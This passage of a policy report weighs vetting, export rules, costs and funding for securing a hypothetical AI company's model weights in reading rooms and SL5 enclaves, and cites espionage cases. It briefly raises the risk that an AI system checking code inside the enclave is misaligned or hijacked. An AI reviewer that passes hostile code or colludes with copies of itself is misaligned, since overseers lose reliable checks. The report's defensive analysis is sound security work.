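State law restricts private checks further. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. A spy who applied to Larkfield could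 read the report and learn what the company suspected. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the monitoring they want is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

AI companies are trying to make up some of the difference by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former CIA officers know which questions to ask, but they no longer have access to the agency's files.

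A recent case suggests the kind of threat that vetting has to address. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, who has been charged but not tried. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

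*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who looked like an ideal applicant on paper. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. An ordinary background check would probably have found nothing alarming. He had also been a part-time partner in a fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology. Under the draft, anyone at level 3 or above would be asked about a second job like that, but many honest engineers have one. The ban on microphones in Red Zones seems a better defence here, provided someone searches for microphones.

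Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. They say companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. They are also unsure how much assurance a company gains by accrediting its own site.

Just Security suggests that if agencies help with vetting, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about each person's access. This would avoid showing a suspect the file. But Larkfield might then move a researcher off her project without knowing why, and she would have nothing specific to dispute. People who are refused a government clearance can usually appeal, and people refused access under a scheme like this should have some equivalent.

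### Foreign researchers

Frontier companies don't publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. Just Security reports the closest figure, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers at roughly 70%.

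These figures are too high for Larkfield's purposes, because someone born in India may have been an American citizen for twenty years. The Economic Innovation Group gives a much lower figure, estimating that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3% of the country's AI workforce. That is too low, because it leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, and because the AI workforce includes many jobs far from frontier research. The true share of non-citizens at a frontier company is probably somewhere in the wide range between these estimates.

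The leading companies were still recruiting abroad in early 2026. Between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI, according to Business Today (2026), citing a Business Insider analysis. These applications are for jobs, so they don't show how many people arrived.

#### Who can be cleared

Executive Order 12968 restricts clearances to US citizens, including naturalised ones. An agency can give a non-citizen limited access if it needs that person's special expertise, but only up to the Secret level, and only to information that the United States could release to the person's own country. The order treats permanent residents as non-citizens, although export law treats them like citizens.

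Suppose 140 of Larkfield's 200 researchers were born abroad and 60 of those have since become citizens. Of the other 80, 50 have green cards and 30 are on visas.

| | 120 citizens | 50 green-card holders | 30 visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that needs a government clearance | Eligible | Limited access at best | Limited access at best |
| A model under export controls | Allowed | Allowed | May need a licence |
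| An unclassified enclave under the SL5 draft | Private vetting | Private vetting, to a standard not yet settled | Private vetting, to a standard not yet settled |

If the government classified the enclave's contents, the project could lose 80 of Larkfield's 200 researchers. An unclassified enclave would let it keep them all, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't worked out what checks on a non-citizen would be equivalent to those on an American. Investigators may struggle to get reliable records from another country, and a hostile government could supply forged ones.

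Larkfield can't avoid the question by hiring only citizens, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject green-card holders for not being citizens unless a law or a government contract requires citizenship.

#### Export rules inside the office

Letting a foreign national see controlled technology in San Francisco counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have worked under this rule for decades. They write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what, and apply for a licence for each person who needs access beyond the plan. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives.

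Nationality affects how hard this is. Researchers from partner countries can sometimes use an exemption. Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for weapons-related technical data. This matters a great deal in AI, because Just Security cites a finding that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China.

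Just Security argues that AI companies should adopt control plans too, but should log the questions people ask a model and the answers it gives. A defence company can record who opened which file, whereas a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Larkfield might have to keep its Chinese researchers away from tests that try to get weapons designs out of a model, while letting them do most other work.

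Just Security recommends that companies vet people by what they do, such as regularly traveling to certain countries or continuing to do business there, and most closely check the few who could move raw weights. That seems better than a rule based on nationality alone. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI had a green card, so an export rule wouldn't have kept him from the company's models.

### The June 2026 access order

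On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut the models off for all customers and blocked its foreign staff from using them.

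Green-card holders were exempt. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, had lost access to the models, but he holds a green card, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

The White House had given executives less than 90 minutes to take the models down, and nearly a week later many employees still didn't understand why. Managers' explanations had changed several times, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays *New York Times* reporting. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the order had little to do with spying by staff, and the foreign researchers lost access because officials chose to use export law.

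The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The decision applied only to those two models, so officials could still impose a similar order on another company's model. Before the June order, officials had also discussed barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to reporting cited by Just Security.

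The episode shows that a company can lose part of its research team in under two hours. It's poor evidence of how much that slows research, because Anthropic hasn't published how many employees it cut off or which projects stopped, its older models stayed available, and 18 days is too short to see whether researchers leave.

Larkfield can prepare by recording each researcher's immigration status and making sure two people can do each important job. An enclave would help in one respect, because Larkfield would know exactly who could reach a model that it used only in-house. It could remove 30 people's access and let the other 170 keep working.

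### Does secrecy slow research?

Almost everyone assumes that it does, but few measurements exist, and none seems to come from an enclave like the one in the draft.

The most careful study, by the economist Daniel Gross, examines the secrecy orders that the US patent office imposed on about 11,000 applications during the Second World War. Gross found that affected companies shifted their patenting into other fields, and that fewer later inventions built on the secret work. This measures the harm to people who couldn't read about an invention. The nearest equivalent at Larkfield would be a research team that isn't allowed to know what another team has discovered.

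The most striking figure from a weapons laboratory comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who ran a group at wartime Los Alamos that did calculations for the atomic bomb. At first its young technicians didn't know what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. He credited the explanation, but the group had also changed its methods and gained experience, and the figure rests on his memory of one team.

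Feynman's technicians still worked behind a fence, in strict secrecy from the outside world, but they now knew more about their own project. If his explanation is right, Larkfield should strictly control what leaves the enclave but let colleagues inside share more with each other. The drawback is that any one spy inside would learn more.

There is even less evidence from AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that while developing its o1 model, OpenAI had let only selected employees discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI finished and released the model, so the restriction didn't stop the work, but outsiders can't tell whether it caused a delay.

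### Would researchers leave?

The case against an enclave is that researchers can earn the same salary at a competitor that lets them keep their phones. Foreign researchers have another reason to leave if they expect to be excluded from the best work. Just Security warns that treating every foreign national as a risk would push talent towards other countries, and that China is actively recruiting. Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a faster route to citizenship for such workers.

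These are opinions, though from people who know the industry. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who have left an AI company, or refused a job, because of its security rules. Many scientists at the weapons laboratories accept such rules for the sake of the work, and some AI researchers might do the same for a chance to work on the strongest models.

The main reply is that AI will soon do much of the research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a company close to that point, and they cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. An AI agent on the outer network can work without a phone signal or a visa. If agents run most of the experiments, a few dozen vetted people might be enough inside the Weight Enclave, and Larkfield could afford to pay them well for the inconvenience.

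This is persuasive for routine experiments, but less so for work on the weights themselves. Suppose agents write 1,000 programs a day that need to run inside the Weight Enclave, and 20 reviewers can each check 25 a day. The backlog would grow by 500 programs a day. Larkfield could let another AI system do the checking, but that system might be misaligned or hijacked. Two copies of one model shouldn't count as two people, because an attack that worked on the first would probably work on the second.

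The reply also depends on timing. Larkfield isn't close to automating its research, so for now it would bear most of the delay and get little of the benefit. It could measure the delay before building anything. One team could work under the draft's rules for three months, with an ordinary model and a locked room, while a similar team worked as usual. Larkfield would then compare how many days each team took to go from idea to result, and ask whether anyone on the first team had started looking for another job.

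## Estimating the cost and deciding who pays

Building a reading room and running it for five years would probably cost Larkfield $0.9 million to $3.3 million. An enclave for its training cluster would cost somewhere between $60 million and $900 million a year. The enclave estimate is so wide mostly because nobody seems to have measured how much top-level security adds to the price of a data centre or how much it slows research.

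### The reading room

A SCIF costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot to build, according to *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine Area Development. Six readers and a briefer could squeeze into 300 square feet, and 600 would give them space for a safe and a terminal. Construction would therefore cost Larkfield $105,000 to $600,000.

The low end looks optimistic for such a small room. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* points out that halving a 600-square-foot SCIF doesn't halve its price. A small room still needs its own lock, alarm system and paperwork.

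The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) can be used to check a cost estimate. It expired in 2014, but it shows how the government has priced these rooms. The method starts with the cost of an ordinary office building, then adds a percentage for each SCIF feature and a separate percentage for security administration, which includes the people who watch the builders.

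| Feature | Added for construction | Added for security administration |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 square feet | 60% | 40% |
| 50,000 square feet or more | 30% | 20% |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0% | 50% |
| Critical or high technical threat, or a very vulnerable building | 0% | 90% |
| No radio shielding | 30% | 10% |
| Radio shielding | 100% | 20% |
| Site in the United States | 10% | 0% |

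For a small, unshielded room facing a modest threat, construction adds 100% to the cost of ordinary office space and security adds another 100%. In the guidance's worked example, ordinary office space costs $252.40 per square foot, so this room would cost an extra $505 per square foot. A shielded room facing a high threat would cost an extra $808. Building prices have risen a lot since 2012, so Larkfield should plan for a figure closer to $1,000 than $350.

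| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $105,000 | $600,000 | 300 or 600 square feet at Area Development's prices |
| Security during construction | $0 | $227,000 | An existing employee does it, or the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' highest US percentages apply |
| Preparing for accreditation | $20,000 | $100,000 | Assumed cost of consultants, tests and repairs |
| **Total to open the room** | **$125,000** | **$927,000** | |
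| Security officer, per year | $100,000 | $250,000 | Assumed: half-time or full-time |
| Rent, alarms and inspections, per year | $30,000 | $100,000 | Assumed |
| Readers' time, per year | $22,000 | $120,000 | Assumed: a two-hour briefing monthly at $150 an hour each, or weekly at $200 |
| **Total per year** | **$152,000** | **$470,000** | |

Over five years, the security officer costs at least twice as much as the construction, but Larkfield needs that officer for its facility clearance even if it never builds a room. Excluding the officer's salary, the room costs about $0.4 million to $2 million over five years.

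Volkov and colleagues believed that SCIFs in AI hubs could easily be worth their cost, but left the calculation for later. They were considering rooms for auditors, not for company staff reading intelligence. The figures support their view for a room this small, provided it is used often enough. If Larkfield gets only three briefings a year, each one could cost more than $100,000, and visiting a government office would be much cheaper.

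### What the data centre costs anyway

Larkfield's 20,000 accelerators, at 72 per rack, fill about 280 racks and would need about 50 megawatts. The power figure is based on an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, which implies about 5,900 racks per gigawatt.

Other estimates are higher. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, gives a figure of $44 billion in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects sites with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

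| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of Larkfield's 50 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Foxconn | Up to $47 billion | Up to $2.35 billion |
| NVIDIA | $50–60 billion | $2.5–3 billion |

These figures are comparable only if they measure power the same way. Epoch's estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of power for the servers. It is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, including cooling and other overheads.

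Larkfield would need the chips and a building even without an enclave, so the enclave's cost is whatever security adds. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the total price. The rest, about $14 million per megawatt on Epoch's figures, covers the building, land, labour, power and cooling. For Larkfield, that means $1.5 billion for equipment and $700 million for everything else.

### The security premium

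Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the extra cost of building to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded walls and racks, double doors, alarmed conduits and spare encryption devices, but don't price them.

The Army's percentages are the closest government figures. For a shielded SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more, they add 140% to the cost of an ordinary office for construction and 90% to 130% for security administration, for a total of 230% to 270%.

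It is hard to choose the base cost to multiply. The low estimate assumes that the protected part of the Texas site covers 100,000 square feet. Adding 230% to the Army's 2012 office price comes to $58 million. That is probably too low, because prices have risen and a shielded hall has to let in 50 megawatts of power and a great deal of cooling water.

For the high estimate, Larkfield could apply a 270% increase to the whole $700 million that it would spend on things other than computers. That would add $1.89 billion, which is best treated as a ceiling because some items, such as electrical transformers, wouldn't cost 3.7 times as much just because the building is secure.

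Larkfield also needs a protected office in San Francisco and some extra machines. In an ordinary data centre, a company can switch the same chips between training and serving customers. Chips inside the enclave can't be used to serve the public, so Larkfield will need more chips in total.

| Extra cost of the enclave | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected building in Texas | $58 million | $1.89 billion | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' percentages, on office space or on everything except computers |
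| Protected office in San Francisco | $10.5 million | $30 million | 150 square feet for each of 200 researchers, at Area Development's prices |
| Shielded racks and special hardware | $15 million | $150 million | Assumed: 1% or 10% of computing equipment |
| Duplicated machines | $75 million | $375 million | Assumed: 5% or 25% of computing equipment |
| **Total** | **$159 million** | **$2.45 billion** | |

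The low total is 9% of the lowest cost estimate for an ordinary 50-megawatt site, and the high total is 82% of the highest. Both totals assume a new building. IAPS warns that adding security to a finished data centre is harder and less cost-effective than designing it in, so converting the rented building in Texas could cost more.

To compare these sums with salaries, Larkfield has to turn them into yearly costs. In Epoch AI's separate model of running costs, the yearly cost is 24% of the price of servers and networks and 13% of the price of buildings, which covers wear and the cost of capital.

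| Yearly cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $9 million | $250 million | 13% of the two protected buildings |
| Special and duplicated hardware | $22 million | $126 million | 24% of the purchase price |
| Guards | $2 million | $15 million | Assumed: 4 or 20 posts, five guards each, at $100,000 or $150,000 a guard |
| Code reviewers, custodians and vetting | $8 million | $60 million | Assumed: 20 people at $400,000 or 100 at $600,000 |
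| **Total before any delay** | **$41 million** | **$451 million** | |

### The cost of slower research

The cost of delay is the share of research lost multiplied by the yearly research budget. In Epoch's model, a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or about $7 million if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 million if it lasts three. Larkfield's cluster would therefore cost $350 million to $650 million a year. Adding 200 researchers at $500,000 to $1 million each brings the research budget to between $450 million and $850 million.

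Nobody has measured how much an enclave like this one slows work. Volkov and colleagues asked whether working in a SCIF would cut auditors' productivity by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten, but did not answer the question. The table uses these three slowdowns and adds a smaller one.

| Research lost | Cost on a $450 million budget | Cost on an $850 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23 million | $43 million |
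| 20% | $90 million | $170 million |
| 50% (a factor of two) | $225 million | $425 million |
| 90% (a factor of ten) | $405 million | $765 million |

If the buildings are cheap to secure, a 2% slowdown costs as much as they do. In the low estimate, a 9% slowdown costs as much as everything else combined. In the high estimate, the slowdown would have to reach 53% to cost as much as everything else.

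These percentages apply to all of Larkfield's research, including experiments on the outer network. If half the work passes through the Weight Enclave and loses 20%, the overall loss is 10%. The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a competitor because Larkfield's model is late. That loss could be larger than the wasted budget, but it's much harder to estimate.

Opening late is also expensive. If an unfinished inspection keeps Larkfield's new site closed for three months, the company loses about $100 million because it has to pay for idle chips. Leaving the chips switched off saves little because electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost, on Epoch's assumptions. Foxconn likewise expects hardware depreciation to be six times the power bill.

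Larkfield could pay for the building now and put off the slowdown. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to full SL5 security within six months of deciding to. A company that prepared this way would pay for the shielding and special hardware years ahead, but its researchers could work under ordinary rules until it had a model worth protecting at that level.

### Which numbers matter most

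Larkfield can find out which inputs are worth more work by setting them all to their low values, then raising one at a time to its high value.

| Input | Increase in yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Premium on the Texas building | $238 million |
| Slowdown, from 5% to 50% | $203 million |
| Duplicated machines | $72 million |
| Reviewers, custodians and vetting | $52 million |
| Shielded racks and special hardware | $32 million |
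| Guards | $13 million |
| San Francisco office | $3 million |

Larkfield should therefore pay an engineering firm to design and price one shielded hall, and run a trial to measure the slowdown, before it spends time negotiating over guards or anything else.

The order of these costs would change for a bigger company. A site 20 times larger doesn't need 20 times as many guards and reviewers, but its research budget may be 20 times larger. On Epoch's model, a one-gigawatt data centre alone costs $8.5 billion a year, so losing 20% of its useful work would cost $1.7 billion a year.

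### Who pays under present rules

The government pays to investigate company staff who need clearances, and DCSA charges no fee for processing a facility clearance. Larkfield pays the other costs: the security officer, the lawyers, any outside directors that DCSA requires, and the salaries of people who can't start classified work until their clearances arrive. For an unclassified enclave, it also pays for all the private vetting.

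The company normally pays to build its own SCIF, and it also pays for any repairs the government's inspector wants. FAS objects that officials approve these rooms for individual customers and contracts, which makes building one a risky investment with an unknown return. If Larkfield builds a room for one agency's contract and then loses the contract, it may have spent a lot of money on a room it has little use for.

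A contractor can sometimes charge security costs to the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, allows charges for guards, depreciation on security equipment, and the cost of meeting military requirements. How much a company recovers depends on the type of contract.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the company's reasonable costs, but only the share that belongs to that contract. Suppose such a contract makes up 5% of Larkfield's business, and the reading room costs $470,000 a year. Larkfield might recover about $23,500 of that if the room serves the whole company, or the full amount if the room exists only for that contract.

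Under a fixed-price contract, Larkfield gets only the agreed price, so it has to include the cost of security in its bid. A competitor that already has a SCIF can bid less. But if the government tightens the security requirements after signing a classified contract, the standard security clause entitles Larkfield to a price adjustment.

Companies usually recover construction costs slowly, through yearly depreciation. A company that builds a room before it has a contract can charge some of the later depreciation to contracts that use the room, but it has nobody to charge if it never wins one.

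These rules do little to help a company that only wants briefings. A threat-sharing partnership isn't a purchase, so Larkfield can't bill for its costs unless the agreement provides money. It also can't bill for an enclave for its commercial model, so customers and investors have to pay for that.

Larkfield's landlord may not want to pay either. Van Nieuwerburgh says AI companies increasingly use data centres that other firms own and finance, and warns that nobody knows what these buildings will be worth later. A shielded hall has few possible tenants, so the landlord would probably ask Larkfield to pay for the shielding at the start or sign a much longer lease.

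### Proposals for sharing the cost

#### Nevo's national programme

Nevo has made the largest proposal that includes a cost estimate. The White House would lead a two-to-three-year effort to develop the hardware, software, vetting and buildings needed for SL5. Officials would first study whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then run small pilot sites for finished models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to be dangerous. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of "tens of billions".

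Nevo doesn't say how large these sites would be, so the security premium can't be calculated from the $20 billion figure. At Epoch's ordinary price, $20 billion would buy about 450 megawatts of computing with no extra security, or about 250 megawatts if security added 82% to the price.

The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's laboratories. Several companies could then share the costs of design, guards and inspections. But they would also store their most valuable secrets alongside their competitors', which would make the site a better target.

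#### Tax relief and purchase commitments

Gekker and colleagues list several other ways to share the cost: direct funding, tax incentives, and promises to buy from companies whose security has reached a verified level. They do not give amounts for any of these.

Tax relief is simple if officials can tell security spending from ordinary construction. A 30% credit on Larkfield's extra costs would be worth $48 million to $730 million. But a company with no profit owes little income tax, so it would benefit only if the government paid the credit in cash or let the company use it against later years' taxes.

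States could start by attaching security conditions to tax relief they already give, which would require no extra spending. Epoch's model assumes no sales tax on data-centre equipment because most states exempt it. Texas's state sales tax is 6.25%, so an exemption on Larkfield's $1.5 billion of equipment would be worth about $94 million, more than half of the low estimate of the enclave's construction premium.

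Under a purchase commitment, the government pays for results. An agency might promise to buy $200 million of computing a year from any company with a verified SL5 site. At a 40% profit margin, Larkfield would earn $80 million a year, enough to cover the low estimate of the enclave's yearly cost, including delay, but less than a tenth of the high estimate. Larkfield would also have to raise the construction money before the first payment, and a bank might not lend against a promise that a later Congress could refuse to fund.

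#### The same duty for every company

The government could instead require every frontier company to meet the same security level. Nevo argues that companies in close competition underinvest in security because each fears losing ground to rivals that don't pay for the same protection. A common rule would remove that fear about American rivals, but not about foreign ones.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with their own money, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need active government support. The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful and wants level 5 ready by 2028 or 2029. Since a rule can't require what nobody can build, a sensible one would begin with level 3 and add level 5 only once someone has a working site.

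NIST's draft on AI data centres could supply some of the technical detail. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft implements the Trump administration's plan for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft makes recommendations, so Congress or a regulator would have to make them mandatory.

#### Cheaper forms of help

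The government could help at little cost by approving shared classified workspaces faster. FAS budgets $0 for its proposal to do this, because private operators would build the rooms and charge rent.

Agencies can also give companies access to security resources they can't buy on their own. Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get encryption devices certified by NSA to a higher standard than the one in their draft. A government programme for trusted chip factories is likewise closed to companies that don't work for the government. Letting Larkfield use both would improve its enclave without a subsidy.

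IAPS wants public money for research into problems that many companies share, such as tampering by suppliers and chips that leak signals. One small suggestion is to add two programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

### Should taxpayers pay?

The main argument for public money is that a theft would hurt the country more than the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it.

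Suppose a theft would cost Larkfield $1 billion and the rest of the country $10 billion, and an enclave would lower the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. The enclave would be worth $50 million a year to Larkfield and $550 million to the country as a whole. If it cost $200 million a year, Larkfield would refuse to build it, even though the country would gain from it.

This argument shows that companies left alone will spend too little. It doesn't show that taxpayers should make up the difference, since the law could require companies to pay for the same enclave. Governments usually make factories pay for their own smoke filters, even though the neighbours benefit most.

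Supporters of public funding can answer that foreign spies cause this harm, and that taxpayers normally pay for defence against foreign states. This argument is reasonable for counterintelligence, which only a government can do properly, but less convincing for walls and locks, because Larkfield chose to build something that spies want and will keep the profits.

#### Can the companies afford it?

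The biggest companies can afford the security. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had capital spending of about $97 billion in 2020 and over four times as much in 2025. The total for 2026 should pass $800 billion. If Nevo's programme cost $20 billion, it would equal about 2.5% of that year's spending. The companies' capital spending is also on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they would be borrowing some of the money, but they could borrow for security as they do for new data centres.

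The high estimate for Larkfield's enclave, including the cost of delay, is $876 million a year, more than its entire research budget. A requirement that Google could easily afford could drive Larkfield out of frontier research and leave fewer, larger companies. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models and lending smaller companies the construction money.

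The evidence for large subsidies is also weaker than it appears. Nevo is a senior author on Gekker and colleagues' paper, so the two proposals aren't independent. Three of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations, including the recommendation for public-private partnerships. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper. The leaders consulted for it ranked such partnerships sixth for importance but didn't place them among the ten most cost-effective priorities, where cost includes effort as well as money.

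#### What the government gets for its money

A company that takes public money may have to accept more government control. If the government owns the building, officials decide who enters it and can threaten to close it during a dispute. Refusing the money wouldn't prevent all government control. In June 2026, the government got Anthropic's two newest models shut off even though it didn't own the data centres.

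The form of the help also affects who controls the model. If the Pentagon pays Larkfield to train a model for it, the government can classify the weights, but a tax credit for shielding would not give it that right. If Larkfield wants to keep selling the model, it should therefore prefer tax relief or a loan over a training contract.

Taxpayers who pay for most of an enclave have a good claim to inspect it and to stop the company from weakening it later. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of officials and companies, so that neither side dominates. That would give the public some control without letting one agency run the site.

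The case for public money is strongest for things that many companies can use and none would develop alone, such as safer chips, better screening of training data and a pilot site whose designs anyone can copy. It would be better to require Larkfield by law to pay for its own walls, with a loan if it can't raise the money.

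## Checking both designs against the same attacks

Larkfield's enclave would cost at least 90 times as much per year as its reading room, yet some attacks would get past both. The table compares the two designs against eight kinds of attack. A reading room is only a way to pass on warnings, so its column shows what an agency would have to know before it could give one.

| Attack | Reading room | Enclave |
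|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Warns, if an agency has seen the same hackers elsewhere | Prevents most attempts, because no network connects it to the outside |
| Bribed or coerced employee | Warns, if an agency is watching the recruiter | Prevents one person from taking the weights alone, but not two who conspire |
| Tampered component | Warns, if an agency knows which product to suspect | Detects some altered parts and limits what the rest can send out |
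| Physical entry | Warns about methods, but rarely about a particular break-in | Prevents or detects most intruders, but not a military attack |
| Departing researcher | Warns, if someone has noticed the researcher's plans | Prevents the copying of files, but does nothing about memory |
| Distillation | Warns, though public warnings do nearly as well | Does nothing for a model on sale |
| Sabotage | Warns, if an agency learns of the plan | Prevents most tampering with software, but does little for the power supply |
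| Theft from a partner's data centre | Warns, if an agency knows the partner has a problem | Does nothing, unless the partner has an enclave too |

The enclave column assumes that Larkfield builds everything in the SL5 draft and that all of it works. Nobody seems to have tested a complete site against real attackers, so these verdicts are judgements.

### Break-ins from outside

Little is public about break-ins at AI data centres. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes research by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone learned from interviews with security officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. The article doesn't name the company or explain how the attackers got in, so we can't tell which defence would have stopped them.

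An enclave should stop most remote attacks, but state hackers can sometimes cross an air gap by infecting a USB drive that somebody plugs in. The security company ESET identified 17 malware toolkits that used such drives, as cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Hackers who reached Larkfield's weights this way would still have to get them out through the capped link or on a guarded disk. A briefing would help only if an agency already knew about the hackers, as in the example of the network switches.

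Spies who enter in person often use a disguise. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid microphones in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Sometimes the victims themselves bring in the listening device. The Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal in 1945, and the Americans took seven years to find the bug inside it.

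A briefing might have told either victim what to look for, but probably not when to look for it. An enclave's rules on vetted builders, escorted visitors and microphones are a better defence against both tricks than a briefing. Larkfield would be most exposed during construction, when strangers come and go every day and the alarms don't work yet.

### Bribery and blackmail

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for Cuba out of conviction. Both had clearances and worked in secure government buildings. Larkfield therefore shouldn't expect vetting and secure buildings to stop every disloyal employee, even if the government does the vetting.

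A recruiter can blackmail an engineer by asking for a favour that seems harmless, then revealing that it was illegal and threatening to report the engineer unless the favours continue. If an agency knew that a particular recruiter was approaching AI researchers, a briefing could be very useful. But all 200 of Larkfield's researchers need the warning, and only six employees can hear it. Ordinary training can teach everyone else to recognise the trick and report it after the first favour.

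The enclave limits what a blackmailed engineer can do, because two people have to approve any critical operation on the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory holidays and job rotation at their fourth level of protection. A custodian can't easily keep something hidden while a colleague does the job for two weeks.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. During the same period, Ding agreed to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own.

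Google nearly caught Ding in December 2023, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. Early that month, security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and on 8 December an investigator questioned him by video call. Ding, who was secretly in China raising money, said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

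About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing, in which he offered to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Google suspended his access to its network about an hour later. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

#### What a briefing would have changed

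The tip worked as a good briefing should, because it named one person and Google could act on it by suspending one account. But Ding had spoken in front of an audience, so the information wasn't secret and Google didn't need a reading room to receive it.

If the investigator had known on 8 December about the presentation, he would probably not have closed the case. Google might then have at least prevented Ding from downloading the stolen files to his own computer. The Department of Justice says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so it must have been after the interview. A warning that December would have come too late to prevent the original uploads, which Ding had finished eight months earlier.

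#### What an enclave would have changed

Ding couldn't have uploaded files to a personal account from an enclave, because its computers can't connect to one. He also couldn't have hidden his trips to China so easily. He had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while he was away, and Google failed to notice that his laptop was in China at the same time. Entering an enclave requires more than a badge, and nobody can work in one remotely.

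An enclave would also have made suspicious transfers easier to spot. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding copied text in a way that removed the labels the software used to recognise confidential documents. In an enclave, data can leave only by a few guarded routes, so the security team has far less to watch.

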